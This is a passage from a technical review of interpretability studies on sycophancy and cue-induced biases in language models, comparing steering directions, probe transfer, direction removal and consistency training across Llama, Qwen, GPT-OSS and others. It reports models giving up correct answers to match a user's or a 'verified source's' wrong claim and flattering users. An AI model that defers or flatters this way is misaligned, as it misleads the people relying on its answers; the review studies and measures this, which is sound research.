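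Part of this gain would appear even if the second vector had no real benefit. A combined vector from balanced data lies close to the plane that the two separate vectors span, so searching the plane covers almost everything that searching along the combined vector does. Searching the plane also means testing more settings, and the lowest of many noisy rates tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. The 2-point gain on factual sycophancy is small enough that this effect alone could explain it. The 7-point gain on opinion sycophancy is better evidence that Llama's two vectors have different effects.

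### When transfer and cosine disagree

The round-cloud formula fits Gupta and colleagues' averages but not these results. From Llama's cosine of −0.11, it predicts a transfer AUROC of 0.44 for both probes, slightly worse than guessing, but the measured values are 0.61 and 0.70. For Gemma, it predicts 0.89 on opinion sycophancy, close to the measured 0.91. On factual sycophancy, it predicts 0.96, but the opinion probe scored 0.87.

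One reason is that the cosines and the AUROCs come from different vectors. Baez and colleagues took the cosines between difference-of-means vectors at one layer, but the probes are logistic regressions trained on activations from all layers. Gupta and colleagues use the same difference-of-means directions for both measures, which is probably why the formula works for them.

A logistic probe can transfer well between two biases whose shifts have a negative cosine if the hidden states vary more along some directions than others. Suppose the standard deviation within each class is 10 along a first axis and 2 along a second. One bias shifts flipped prompts by (5, 4) and the other by (−5, 4). The cosine between these shifts is −0.22, and a difference-of-means probe from the first bias scores 0.45 on the second. An ideal logistic probe divides each component of the shift by the variance along that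 axis, which gives weights of (0.05, 1) for the first bias. This probe depends almost entirely on the second axis, where both biases shift prompts in the same direction, so it scores 0.90 on the second bias. The second bias's own logistic probe scores 0.93.

Both measures are correct here. The biases shift the hidden state in opposite directions along the noisy axis and in the same direction along the quiet one. The cosine mostly reflects the larger shift, while a logistic probe gives more weight to the more reliable one.

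Wording could also explain the transfer. Baez and colleagues read the hidden states after the model has replied, and the reply often shows whether the model gave in. In their examples, a factual capitulation begins with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and an opinion capitulation with "You're right to push back." A probe that detects this kind of phrase would work on both. As a control, they trained a classifier only on word frequencies in the replies. It scored 0.97 on factual and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama, not far below the probes' scores.

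They tested this classifier only on the kind of sycophancy it was trained on. Testing it on the other kind would show how much transfer can come from shared wording. Using Llama's layer-10 steering vectors as probes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of vector. Gupta and colleagues read the hidden state before the model answers, so the wording of a reply cannot affect their matrix.

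### What a transferred probe may be reading

An AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence that two biases share a representation. If a bias's own probe scores 0.90, a direction whose cosine with that probe is only 0.2 is enough to predict the bias's flips with an AUROC of 0.60. The equivalent test in neuroscience has the same weakness. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* trained classifiers to tell from activity in the primary visual cortex where a striped pattern appeared in a person's view, then tested them on stripes at other angles. The paper reports that success on this test, which researchers usually take as evidence that the brain represents position the same way at every angle, can be a false positive.

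A probe may also transfer because it detects something unrelated to the cues, such as the model's uncertainty. That probe would predict flips for every bias, even if each cue acted on the model differently. The two biases in the earlier example shared only question difficulty, and their directions had a cosine of 0.64. If each probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on its own bias, the formula would predict a transfer AUROC of 0.75 from difficulty alone.

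Gupta and colleagues used uncued prompts to check for question difficulty, but only in base models. Running the same check on the instruction-tuned models behind the transfer matrix would show whether a probe's predictions depend on the question rather than the cue. A simpler baseline, which uses only the model's output, is the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Sadeghi and Becker compare their probe with this baseline in a separate experiment on wrong answers. If the entropy of the uncued answer predicted flips as well as a transferred probe does, the model's uncertainty would be enough to explain the transfer.

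Even a probe that responds to the cue might read features that have little effect on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

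Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 percent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6 percent, and removing 16 random ones changed it on 1 percent. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's score. Probes for two biases could transfer well because both rely on probe-only features that the model's answer hardly depends on. Cross-steering tests whether the biases share something that changes the answer.

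## Steering one bias with another bias's direction

In a cross-steering test, researchers take prompts on which one bias changed the model's answer from correct to wrong. They then subtract another bias's direction while the model runs and count how many answers become correct again.

### What to compare a borrowed direction with

A 15 percent recovery with another bias's direction is impressive if the bias's own direction recovers 16 percent, and much less so if it recovers 60. Some targets also respond to almost any learned vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) took vectors learned from several cues and datasets and tested each in the others' settings, to see whether they make models acknowledge a cue in their written reasoning. The effect depended mainly on the setting tested and was roughly the same wherever the vector came from.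 The paper also measured the effect of each setting's own vector on one half of its items and the effects of the other vectors on the other half, since shared items could make the two agree by chance.

Steering with a random direction of equal strength shows how much recovery comes from disturbing the model at all. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used this control for sycophancy and also measured disturbance by perplexity, which is higher when the steered text is less probable under the unsteered model.

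Random directions are a weak control, though, because they spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, and hidden states hardly vary along most of them. A direction computed from real prompts lies where hidden states do vary, so it may change answers regardless of what it represents. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a targeted vector, although they were not fitted to sycophancy. A direction computed from shuffled labels, or from an unrelated property of the prompts, is therefore a stricter control.

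Some studies also steer along a direction orthogonal (perpendicular) to the learned one. If researchers choose it at random, this control adds little to an ordinary random-direction control, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is already almost perpendicular to any other. Splitting the borrowed direction is more informative. In the earlier example, the guess direction $g$ = (0.6, 0.8) has 0.6 units along the fabricated-answer direction $f$ = (1, 0) and 0.8 units perpendicular to it. Testing whether steering along the perpendicular part alone changes fabricated-answer flips would show whether the borrowed direction works through its overlap with $f$ or through something else.

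Recovery also has to be interpreted together with preservation, because random answers are sometimes right. If steering replaces a share $q$ of the answers with a random letter out of four, it corrects $q/4$ of the flipped answers and preserves $1 - 3q/4$ of the correct ones. At 90 percent preservation, this scrambling could produce a recovery of only about 3 percent, but at 40 percent preservation it could produce 20 percent.

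### Borrowed directions in Llama and Qwen

Gupta and colleagues ran the test on two of their five models, and their paper reports these average recoveries:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | 0.5 | 4 |
| The bias's own direction | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's direction | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random direction | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Steering a bias with another bias's direction achieves 75 percent of the recovery from its own direction on Llama and 72 percent on Qwen. Subtracting the random direction's recovery from both recoveries lowers these shares to 74 percent on Llama and 63 percent on Qwen. On this measure, Llama's biases are at least as interchangeable as Qwen's.

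Cosines and probe transfer gave the opposite ranking, with far more overlap in Qwen than in Llama. Gupta and colleagues say the crossover is consistent with the "moderate" cosines between biases. That may be true of Qwen, but the six Llama cosines they publish for the four-bias set average only 0.10.

Llama's cosines predict the result poorly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a bias's flips depend only on movement along its own direction. At a strength of 0.5, a borrowed direction with a cosine of 0.10 moves the hidden state 0.05 units along the target's own direction. Llama's own directions recover only 7.4 percent of flips at twice that distance, so borrowed ones should recover even less, but they recover 21.9 percent.

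A few closely related pairs can't account for the gap. Distractor Fact and Suggested Answer have a cosine of 0.556 in Llama, but they make up only two of the 30 direction-target combinations among the six main biases. The most informative pair would be Suggested Answer and Post Hoc, whose cosine in Llama is −0.25. Subtracting one of these directions moves the state the wrong way along the other, so any recovery would have to have another cause. Gupta and colleagues report averages over all pairs, so the result for this pair can't be seen.

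### How nearly perpendicular directions could still work

Strong steering is one possible explanation. Llama was steered at a strength of 0.5, five times its operating strength of 0.1. Since 0.5 recovers far more than 0.1, it must have failed the requirement to preserve 90 percent of correct answers. Steering this strongly might also reach the limit of what steering can achieve, which would let a poorly aimed direction work about as well as a well-aimed one.

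Scrambling alone would not easily explain Llama's 21.9 percent, because the share of correct answers preserved would have to drop to about 34 percent. Steering strength can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen's strength of 4 is also its operating strength. At that strength, the biases' own directions preserved 94.8 percent of correct answers, so scrambling could account for less than 2 points of recovery. But Gupta and colleagues report preservation only for each bias's own direction, and the borrowed directions may preserve fewer correct answers in both models.

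Llama's biases may also share a direction in the middle layers that does not show up in the joined cosine. Steering could still act through that direction, because Gupta and colleagues subtract each layer's part of the steering direction at that layer. The overlap might not show up in the joined probes either. Steering one layer at a time and comparing each result with the cosine at that layer would test this.

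A shared later step could also explain why steering works across biases. If a later layer adds two biases' signals together, subtracting along one bias's direction can correct the other's flips even when the cosine between the directions is zero, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) proposes a shared mechanism of roughly this kind, in which attention heads route information from the cue to the answer. The paper notes that these heads may overlap with heads that select answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Its account allows different biases to occupy different directions, so a shared circuit is compatible with low cosines.

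If this explanation is right, adding one bias's direction to prompts on which the model resisted another bias should cause flips. Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They report only that adding a bias's direction raises the rate of suggested answers for that same bias.

The remaining possibility is that the directions weaken the model's use of cues in general. The model answers every flipped question correctly without the cue, so anything that reduces the influence of added material will restore the right answer, whichever bias is involved. Steering with a random direction would not detect this, because a random direction has no particular effect on cue use.

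*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a related problem by testing agreement with opposite stances on the same issue. On one set of opinions, steering along a sycophancy direction cut agreement by 92 percent for one stance and 75 percent for the other. It also cut agreement with correct factual statements by 20 percent. Steering apparently made the model disagree more, whether or not agreeing would have been sycophantic.

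For cue-induced biases, the equivalent test would use cues that point to the correct answer on questions the model otherwise gets wrong. Under steering, the model should keep the accuracy it gains from these cues if the direction removes only bias, and lose it if the direction reduces all cue use. Gupta and colleagues dropped every pair in which the cue suggested the correct letter, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

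The Llama result is hard to explain with completely separate mechanisms, because directions borrowed from other biases recover 27 times as many answers as a random direction. The results don't show a single shared direction either, since a bias's own direction is still about 1.3 times as effective as a borrowed one on Llama and 1.4 times on Qwen. The biases may share a later processing step, or steering may make the model rely less on cues in general. Both explanations fit the numbers, but only under the second would steering be expected to make the model ignore useful information too.

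### When random directions reduce bias too

Huang and colleagues also tested cross-steering on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They measured bias as the share of responses that counted as biased. Steering with a direction from the same group of biases changed this score by −0.14 on average, and steering with a direction from another group changed it by −0.13, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.61). They cite this result in the main text of their paper as evidence that the directions generalise and capture structure relevant to many biases.

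Their own controls undercut that claim. They drew 100 random directions, scaled them to the length of the learned ones, and applied both kinds at a strength of 1.5. The average changes in bias score were:

| Group of biases | Llama, learned | Llama, random | Qwen, learned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
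| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences is significant, and the smallest p-value is 0.187. Directions orthogonal to the learned ones gave the same result. If a random direction reduces bias about as well as a learned one, another group's direction will too, whether or not the two groups' biases share a representation.

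Huang and colleagues accept in the appendix that their controls are consistent with a general effect of perturbing the model. But they also claim that the learned directions "consistently outperform controls" and that the advantage is "systematic and unidirectional". These claims don't match their table, where the random directions did better in three of the eight cases. A fair coin would land heads at least five times in eight about 36 percent of the time. The average change was −0.120 for learned directions and −0.113 for random ones. The data are not good evidence that the learned directions encode anything common to the biases.

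Damage to the model probably explains much of the reduction. In a preliminary test on simple factual questions, accuracy fell from 100 to 6.7 percent at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. If something similar happened at 1.5, many replies may have counted as not "biased" because they no longer answered the question. Llama lost almost no ability in the later tests on 25 benchmarks, but those tests used a strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The headline reductions of 26 to 32 percent came from steering Llama much more strongly, at 1.6 to 3.0.

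Gupta and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because recovery requires the one correct letter, which a damaged model seldom produces by accident. Random directions recovered very little, but in Qwen the random direction achieved a third of the borrowed direction's recovery, so the experiment still needs the random-direction control.

### A verified source against a user

Kumar and Chopra ran the reverse experiment, starting with directions that are almost parallel and testing whether their effects differ. They used two cues that support the same wrong answer to the same trivia question. One attributes the answer to a verified source: "According to the verified source, the answer is X." The other comes from the user: "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is X."

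The verified source was usually more persuasive than the user. It raised the wrong-answer rate of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, by 79.3 percentage points, while the user raised it by 20.8. In Qwen3.5, the user's effect was 85 percent as large as the verified source's. Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note. Hedged suggestions always flipped the fewest answers and verified attributions the most, so compliance depended on the note's wording as well as its presence.

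To test the mechanism, they projected the verified-source direction or the user direction out of the hidden state at one layer and measured how often the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer. As a control, they removed an "assistant direction", which separates the model's default persona from other personas that it role-plays. The table gives the change in wrong answers, in percentage points:

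| Model | Direction removed | Verified-source cue | User cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Verified source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Verified source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| GPT-OSS | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Verified source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |

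In each row, for all three models, removing a direction has a larger effect on its own cue than on the other cue. But the cues start from different error rates, which distorts this comparison. Before any direction was removed, GPT-OSS gave the wrong answer on about 96 percent of the verified-source prompts and 34 percent of the user prompts, so the verified-source rate had much more room to fall.

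Comparing directions within a column avoids this difficulty because every number then comes from the same prompts. In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, steering with a cue's own direction changes compliance with that cue far more than steering with the borrowed direction, which is good evidence of a double dissociation. In OLMo-3.1, the user direction has no effect on verified-source compliance, but the verified-source direction reduces user compliance slightly more than the user direction does. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the fairest reading is that both directions work equally well on the user cue.

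OLMo-3.1's result also depends on the layer. The table uses layer 22. In separate runs at layer 15, removing the user direction left 29 percent of answers wrong on user prompts, while removing the verified-source direction left 55.5 percent wrong. At that layer, removing a cue's own direction did reduce wrong answers the most for each cue.

General disturbance does not explain these effects, since removing a random direction changed the results by no more than 1 to 2 points. The related "authority direction", computed from both correct and wrong endorsements, also caused no detectable loss of accuracy on two tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although the intervals do not rule out losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the edited models still benefit from correct information in a verified source.

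### Nearly parallel directions with different effects

The cosine similarity between the verified-source and user directions is 0.914 in Qwen3.5, 0.995 in GPT-OSS and 0.901 in OLMo-3.1 at the layers where the authors removed them. Judged by cosine similarity alone, they would look like a single direction. Both come from presence contrasts, so it is unsurprising that they have a large component in common.

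A small example shows how such similar vectors can have different effects. Suppose neutral prompts are at (0, 0), verified-source prompts at (7, 1) and user prompts at (7, −1). The first coordinate represents whether someone has endorsed an answer, and the second represents who endorsed it. The directions from neutral to the two cues have a cosine similarity of (49 − 1) / 50 = 0.96.

Now suppose that the model follows the verified source whenever the second coordinate is at least 1. Removing the verified-source direction moves the state (7, 1) to (0, 0), and the model stops complying. Removing the user direction instead gives

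$$(7, 1) - \frac{48}{50}\,(7, -1) = (0.28,\ 1.96)$$

Almost all of the shared part is gone, but the part specific to the verified source has nearly doubled, and the model still complies. The same arithmetic may explain why removing one direction increased compliance with the other cue in GPT-OSS.

Kumar and Chopra favour this kind of account but call it an interpretation, because they did not remove the shared component by itself. Their removal results fit this account. In the example, removing either direction eliminates nearly all of the shared component, so if compliance depended mainly on that component, each removal would have reduced compliance with both cues.

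Other evidence that the shared component matters is weaker. The researchers added the authority direction during SYCON, a benchmark in which a user repeats a false premise over five turns. The share of dialogues in which the model gave up its initial objection rose from 39 to 91 percent in GPT-OSS and from 45 to 63 percent in Qwen3.5. They take this as a sign that the shared component also makes models yield to users.

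However, these were the largest increases among the settings tested. In GPT-OSS, weaker steering at the same layer lowered the rate to 24.5 percent. In one GPT-OSS dialogue described in the paper, the steered model fell into repetitive loops, and the judge counted its failure to reject the premise as acceptance. Some of the increase may therefore reflect damaged replies rather than deference.

### Changing only the cue-specific part

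The authors also tested the cue-specific part more directly, with what they call an attribution patch. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each cue in 800 prompts and subtracted the neutral average. This gave a verified-source shift $s$ and a user shift $u$. The patch direction is the difference between the two, minus whatever lies along their average:

$$m = \frac{s+u}{2}, \qquad d = (s-u) - \frac{(s-u)\cdot m}{m \cdot m}\,m$$

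In the example above, $s$ = (7, 1) and $u$ = (7, −1), so $m$ = (7, 0) and $d$ = (0, 2). Subtracting $d$ from the verified-source state gives the user state and leaves the shared coordinate unchanged.

They added or subtracted the patch at every word of the cue and measured the change on 512 new questions. The prompt text stayed the same. An answer counted as compliant if the model gave the wrong option a higher probability than the correct one. All values are in percentage points:

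| Model | Gap between the cues | Verified source shifted towards user | User shifted towards verified source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

Shifting the verified-source prompts towards the user closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap. The effect had the predicted sign at five neighbouring layers, with three wordings of the cue, and whether the cue came before or after the question. On Qwen3.5, patches at random or shuffled positions changed compliance by at most about half a point.

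This is better evidence than the removal table, because Kumar and Chopra fixed the layer and the size of the patch before evaluating it, whereas they chose many of their other settings for having the largest effect. Some effect was expected, since a patch that made one cue's hidden states identical to the other's would make the model behave largely as if it had read the other cue. But a single direction, with the shared part removed, accounts for more than half of the difference, and this is the informative finding. Because the cues also differ in wording, they do not claim that the patch changes only the identity of the speaker.

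### Where removal gave no clear answer

OLMo-2 is left out of the table of removals and the paper's causal claim because its control failed. Removing the verified-source direction at layer 22 lowered compliance with that cue by 65.9 points, but removing the assistant direction, the control, lowered it by 70.1 points.

At that layer, the verified-source and assistant directions have a cosine of only 0.011, but removing either has almost the same effect. Going by cosine, the user direction should have been the closer substitute, since its cosine with the verified-source direction is 0.913, but removing it lowered verified-source compliance by only 2.3 points. Runs at layer 16 look more like those of the other models, but their results on the assistant control conflict, and the paper does not count them as a replication.

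Removing Gemma-4's authority direction lowered compliance with the verified source from 58.7 to 55.8 percent, and a stronger edit left it at 58.6. Adding the direction to neutral prompts flipped 10.6 percent of answers in one run but only 1.7 percent in a repeat run. The hidden states' positions along the direction still tracked the strength of the cue perfectly across wordings.

Kumar and Chopra did not compare the verified-source and user cues on Gemma-4, so their results don't show whether the two cues share a mechanism in that model. A null result from cross-steering would not have shown this either, because when a direction can't control its own bias, its failure to change another bias is not evidence that the two are separate.

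*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports the opposite mismatch, in which refusal directions that point different ways have similar effects when used for steering.

### Agreement and praise

In some cases, the angles between directions do match the effects of steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared three behaviours: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's wrong claim), genuine agreement (repeating a correct one) and sycophantic praise (flattering the user). They used simple arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual questions, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model might agree, flatter the user, do both or do neither. They varied agreement and praise independently so that praise would not be a proxy for agreement.

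In Qwen3-30B, the difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction's cosine with each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Measuring at only one layer could therefore have suggested either that the two kinds of agreement share a representation or that they don't.

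Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the model by adding each direction in turn and measured all three behaviours. Each direction strongly changed the behaviour it came from and had little effect on the other two. These effects first appeared around layer 20, by which point the agreement directions were diverging. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The evidence is stronger for separating praise from agreement than for separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. In the main test, steering increased sycophantic agreement and decreased genuine agreement. If both depended on one agreement direction, the first edit should also have raised genuine agreement, and the second should also have lowered sycophantic agreement. But the model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones before steering, so there was little room for either change and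 the test could hardly have detected a shared direction.

The praise result does not have this limitation, because sycophantic agreement started near zero and adding the praise direction could have raised it but did not. The paper also reports that the behaviours remain separable on two harder benchmarks. One of these drops the requirement that the model know the answer, which should leave more room for agreement rates to rise or fall.

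## Comparing how the biases behave

If biases that behave alike also shared a direction, researchers could sort them by behaviour without examining any activations. They can stress-test the idea by predicting a high cosine between the directions of two biases that behave alike and a low cosine for two that behave differently, then measuring both.

### Two biases that look alike

Gupta and colleagues ran the first half of this test on Post Hoc and Suggested Answer. Both cues put a wrong answer letter in the prompt, which the model then tends to repeat. The cosines between the two directions are:

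| Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +0.34 | +0.40 | +0.12 | +0.33 |

In four of the five models, the value is at or below the average cosine between that model's biases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two biases do not share a direction in any family.

Noise does not explain the low values in Llama and Qwen. In Llama, these two biases have the most reliable directions, and dividing by the noise ceiling only changes the value from −0.25 to −0.28. In Qwen, it changes the value from 0.34 to 0.37. The OLMo value is less reliable because OLMo's Post Hoc direction depends on 26 resisted prompts.

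Cosines of 0.34 and 0.40 are still far larger than random vectors would give, so the directions may be related even though they differ. If the earlier formula linking cosine to AUROC holds in Gemma, the Suggested Answer direction should score about 0.65 on Post Hoc flips, compared with 0.83 for Post Hoc's own direction. A score of 0.65 would fit a shared component plus parts specific to each bias. In Llama the formula gives 0.39, which is worse than guessing, because the two directions partly oppose each other.

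The result also comes from only one pair. If looking alike had nothing to do with direction, and a pair fell below its model's average half the time, it would do so in at least four of five independent models about 19 percent of the time. The result shows that look-alike biases do not always share a direction, but it is weak evidence about whether they tend to.

The result also depends on which pair of biases is compared. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Post Hoc and Wrong Few-Shot are perhaps the biases most similar to Suggested Answer. In that paper's version of Wrong Few-Shot, the wrongly labelled example is the test question itself, so this cue also gives the model a wrong answer to repeat. The cosine between Wrong Few-Shot and Suggested Answer is 0.836 in Qwen and 0.099 in Llama. If Gupta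 and colleagues had picked this pair, the prediction would have succeeded in Qwen.

Biases with different directions may also depend on the same attention heads. For four cue types, including Post Hoc and Suggested Answer, *Many Biases, One Circuit* replaced the last-token outputs of a few heads with their outputs on the same prompt without the cue. Replacing the outputs of eight heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of answer flips in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while doing so for random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. In Llama and Gemma, heads chosen without data from one cue type still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the flips caused by that type.

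In Llama, Post Hoc and Suggested Answer largely depend on the same heads, even though their directions have a negative cosine similarity. This is possible because a head can write different vectors in response to different cues. Resetting a head removes everything the cue contributed through it, so the experiment shows which heads carry each cue's influence but not whether they carry the same signal for both cues.

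### Two biases that look unlike

Suggested Answer and Spurious Few-Shot Squares provide the reverse test because they look different. In the first, a user offers an answer. In the second, nobody suggests an answer, but solved examples contain a pattern that points to a wrong option. Their cosine in Qwen is 0.733, more than twice the value for the look-alike pair, while in Llama it is 0.042. Expecting a low cosine because the biases look different would therefore be right in Llama but wrong in Qwen.

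The two cues may be more similar than they sound. Gupta and colleagues describe the pattern as example questions that end in the word "squares". Chua and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe a black square beside the right option in the examples and beside a wrong option in the final question. If Gupta and colleagues' prompts follow the original design, both cues point to one option of the question being asked.

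Question difficulty could also raise the Qwen cosine, since both cues may mostly flip questions that Qwen only just gets right. Testing this requires checking which questions each cue flips.

### Whether the same questions flip

Checking whether two cues flip the same questions more often than difficulty predicts is a better test of similar behaviour than comparing their flip rates. Two cues could each flip a third of the questions with no overlap, so similar rates don't establish similar behaviour. Different rates don't rule it out either. In Kumar and Chopra's models, a verified source flipped more answers than a user did, which might only mean that it is a stronger cue.

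Consider an invented example. A model answers 400 questions correctly without a cue. It then answers each question once with a user's guess and once with a fabricated earlier answer:

| | Flips under the fabricated answer | Resists the fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flips under the guess | 62 | 78 |
| Resists the guess | 58 | 202 |

Of the 400 questions, the guess flips 140 and the fabricated answer flips 120. If the two sets were unrelated, about 140 × 120 / 400 = 42 questions would flip under both, but 62 do. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association, is (62 × 202) / (78 × 58), or about 2.8.

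Now split the same questions by how confident the model was without a cue:

| | Both cues | Guess only | Fabricated answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 least confident | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 most confident | 2 | 18 | 18 | 162 |

By chance, we would expect 120 × 100 / 200 = 60 shared flips in the less confident half and 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 in the more confident half. The observed counts match exactly, so the odds ratio is 1 in each half and difficulty explains the entire overlap. If 12 questions in the more confident half had flipped under both cues, with the flip rates unchanged, the overlap would be six times what we would expect by chance and would need another explanation.

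Real confidence scores are a weaker control than this example suggests. *Many Biases, One Circuit* measures confidence as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the next best option. That difference predicts flips with an AUROC of only 0.69, so some effect of difficulty would probably remain within each half. It would help to use more confidence bands and to compare the pair's excess overlap with that of other pairs in the same model.

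The same paper also reports experiments that used steering to change the model's confidence directly. In 13 settings where steering changed confidence and kept accuracy high, it had no consistent effect on flips. Confidence can therefore help predict which questions the model flips on without causing it to flip.

When flip rates are high, it is hard to interpret overlap between the questions that two biases flip. On Llama, Post Hoc flips 73 percent of the retained pairs and Suggested Answer flips 34 percent. If both biases acted through one shared direction and Post Hoc had the stronger effect, nearly all Suggested Answer flips should also be Post Hoc flips, but about 73 percent would be even if the biases were unrelated. On OLMo, Post Hoc flips 99 percent, so the overlap would be nearly complete in either case. Gupta and colleagues publish only total counts for each bias and dataset, which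 do not show which questions flipped.

### Whether susceptibility rises together across models

Those totals do allow a comparison between models. The table below gives the share of retained pairs that flip, calculated from the published counts:

| Bias | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | 13% | 14% | 34% | 37% | 43% |
| Post Hoc | 28% | 38% | 73% | 67% | 99% |
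| Wrong Few-Shot | 12% | 25% | 53% | 64% | 60% |
| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 27% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 49% |

The models rank in almost the same order on Post Hoc as on Suggested Answer, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Wrong Few-Shot also has a correlation of 0.9 with Suggested Answer, while Spurious Few-Shot Squares has a correlation of zero. By this measure, the biases that give the model an answer to repeat behave alike, and Squares behaves differently.

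Qwen's directions suggest a different grouping, with Squares close to Suggested Answer and Post Hoc further away. The two measures can disagree because a correlation across models could come from differences in training that raise several biases at once through separate mechanisms. Such a correlation also cannot describe any one model.

Five models are very few. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 5 have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more with a given order, so a single result that high has about a 4 percent probability by chance. The retained questions also differ between models and biases. A better study would use dozens of models, keep the questions the same throughout, and adjust for each model's accuracy.

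### Whether one prompt reduces both biases

A third measure is whether an instruction that reduces one bias also reduces the other. For example, one could tell the model "The user's guess may be wrong" in one condition and "Earlier answers in this conversation may be wrong" in another, then test both instructions on both cues. If each instruction worked only on the cue it mentions, the biases would be behaviourally separable. An equal effect on both cues would suggest that the biases have something in common, but it might occur only because any warning makes the model more careful.

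An unrelated instruction of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from adding text. As with steering, the test also needs cues that point to the right answer, to check whether the instruction makes the model ignore useful information too.

The effect of adding a warning can also depend on the starting prompt. Chua and colleagues' prompts for Post Hoc, Wrong Few-Shot and Distractor Argument already include a statement that the suggested answer is not necessarily correct. A new warning might therefore have little further effect on these biases and more on Suggested Answer, even if all of them respond to warnings in the same way.

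### Training against one bias

Fine-tuning gives another kind of behavioural evidence. If training a model to resist one cue also makes it resist another, the biases those cues trigger may have something in common. Consistency training teaches a model to resist a cue by training it to respond to a cued prompt as it would without the cue.

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason through questions that contained no cue about the answer. They then added a suggested answer to each question and fine-tuned the model to give its original response. They also trained a control model on the same kind of responses, with no cue in the prompts.

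They measured how much more often each model gave the suggested wrong answer with the cue than without it. Training cut this difference from 23 to 3 percentage points for Suggested Answer, a reduction of 86 percent. Across eight biases that were not in the training data, the average fell from 43 to 27 points, or by 37 percent. The control reduced it by 12 percent. The table shows how much of each original bias remained:

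| Bias tested | After control training | After BCT on Suggested Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | 72% | 14% |
| Wrong Few-Shot | 78% | 29% |
| Are You Sure | 78% | 34% |
| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 66% | 41% |
| Distractor Fact | 87% | 42% |
| Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight | 97% | 73% |
| Post Hoc | 95% | 74% |
| Distractor Argument | 108% | 89% |
| Positional Bias | 94% | 95% |

Chua and colleagues see no obvious pattern in these differences. Post Hoc improved much less than Squares, even though it looks more like the trained bias. But the later Qwen results do suggest a pattern. Wrong Few-Shot, Squares and Distractor Fact, the three biases that cluster with Suggested Answer in Qwen, improved more than Post Hoc and Distractor Argument, which lie outside the cluster.

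If the order were random, those three would take the top three of five places one time in ten. The comparison was also made after the results were known, and it involves two different models, only one of which reasoned in writing. It is weak evidence that directions determine what transfers, but it is a reason to run the training experiment and the cosine comparison on the same model.

The exception in the last row, Positional Bias, supports another explanation, that the model learned to ignore text added to the prompt. This bias concerns the order of two options, so the prompt contains no added text, and Chua and colleagues suggest that the model therefore had nothing to learn to ignore. Variety in the training cues also helped. When training used a single wording of the suggested answer instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on the other biases was only 20 percent.

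### Transfer depends on the training method

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that transfer between biases can depend heavily on the training method, which suggests that transfer doesn't reveal a fixed relationship between two biases. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B against Distractor Argument with two methods and tested five other biases. One method was BCT. The other, rate matching, samples many answers with and without the cue and rewards the model for giving the suggested letter equally often in both cases.

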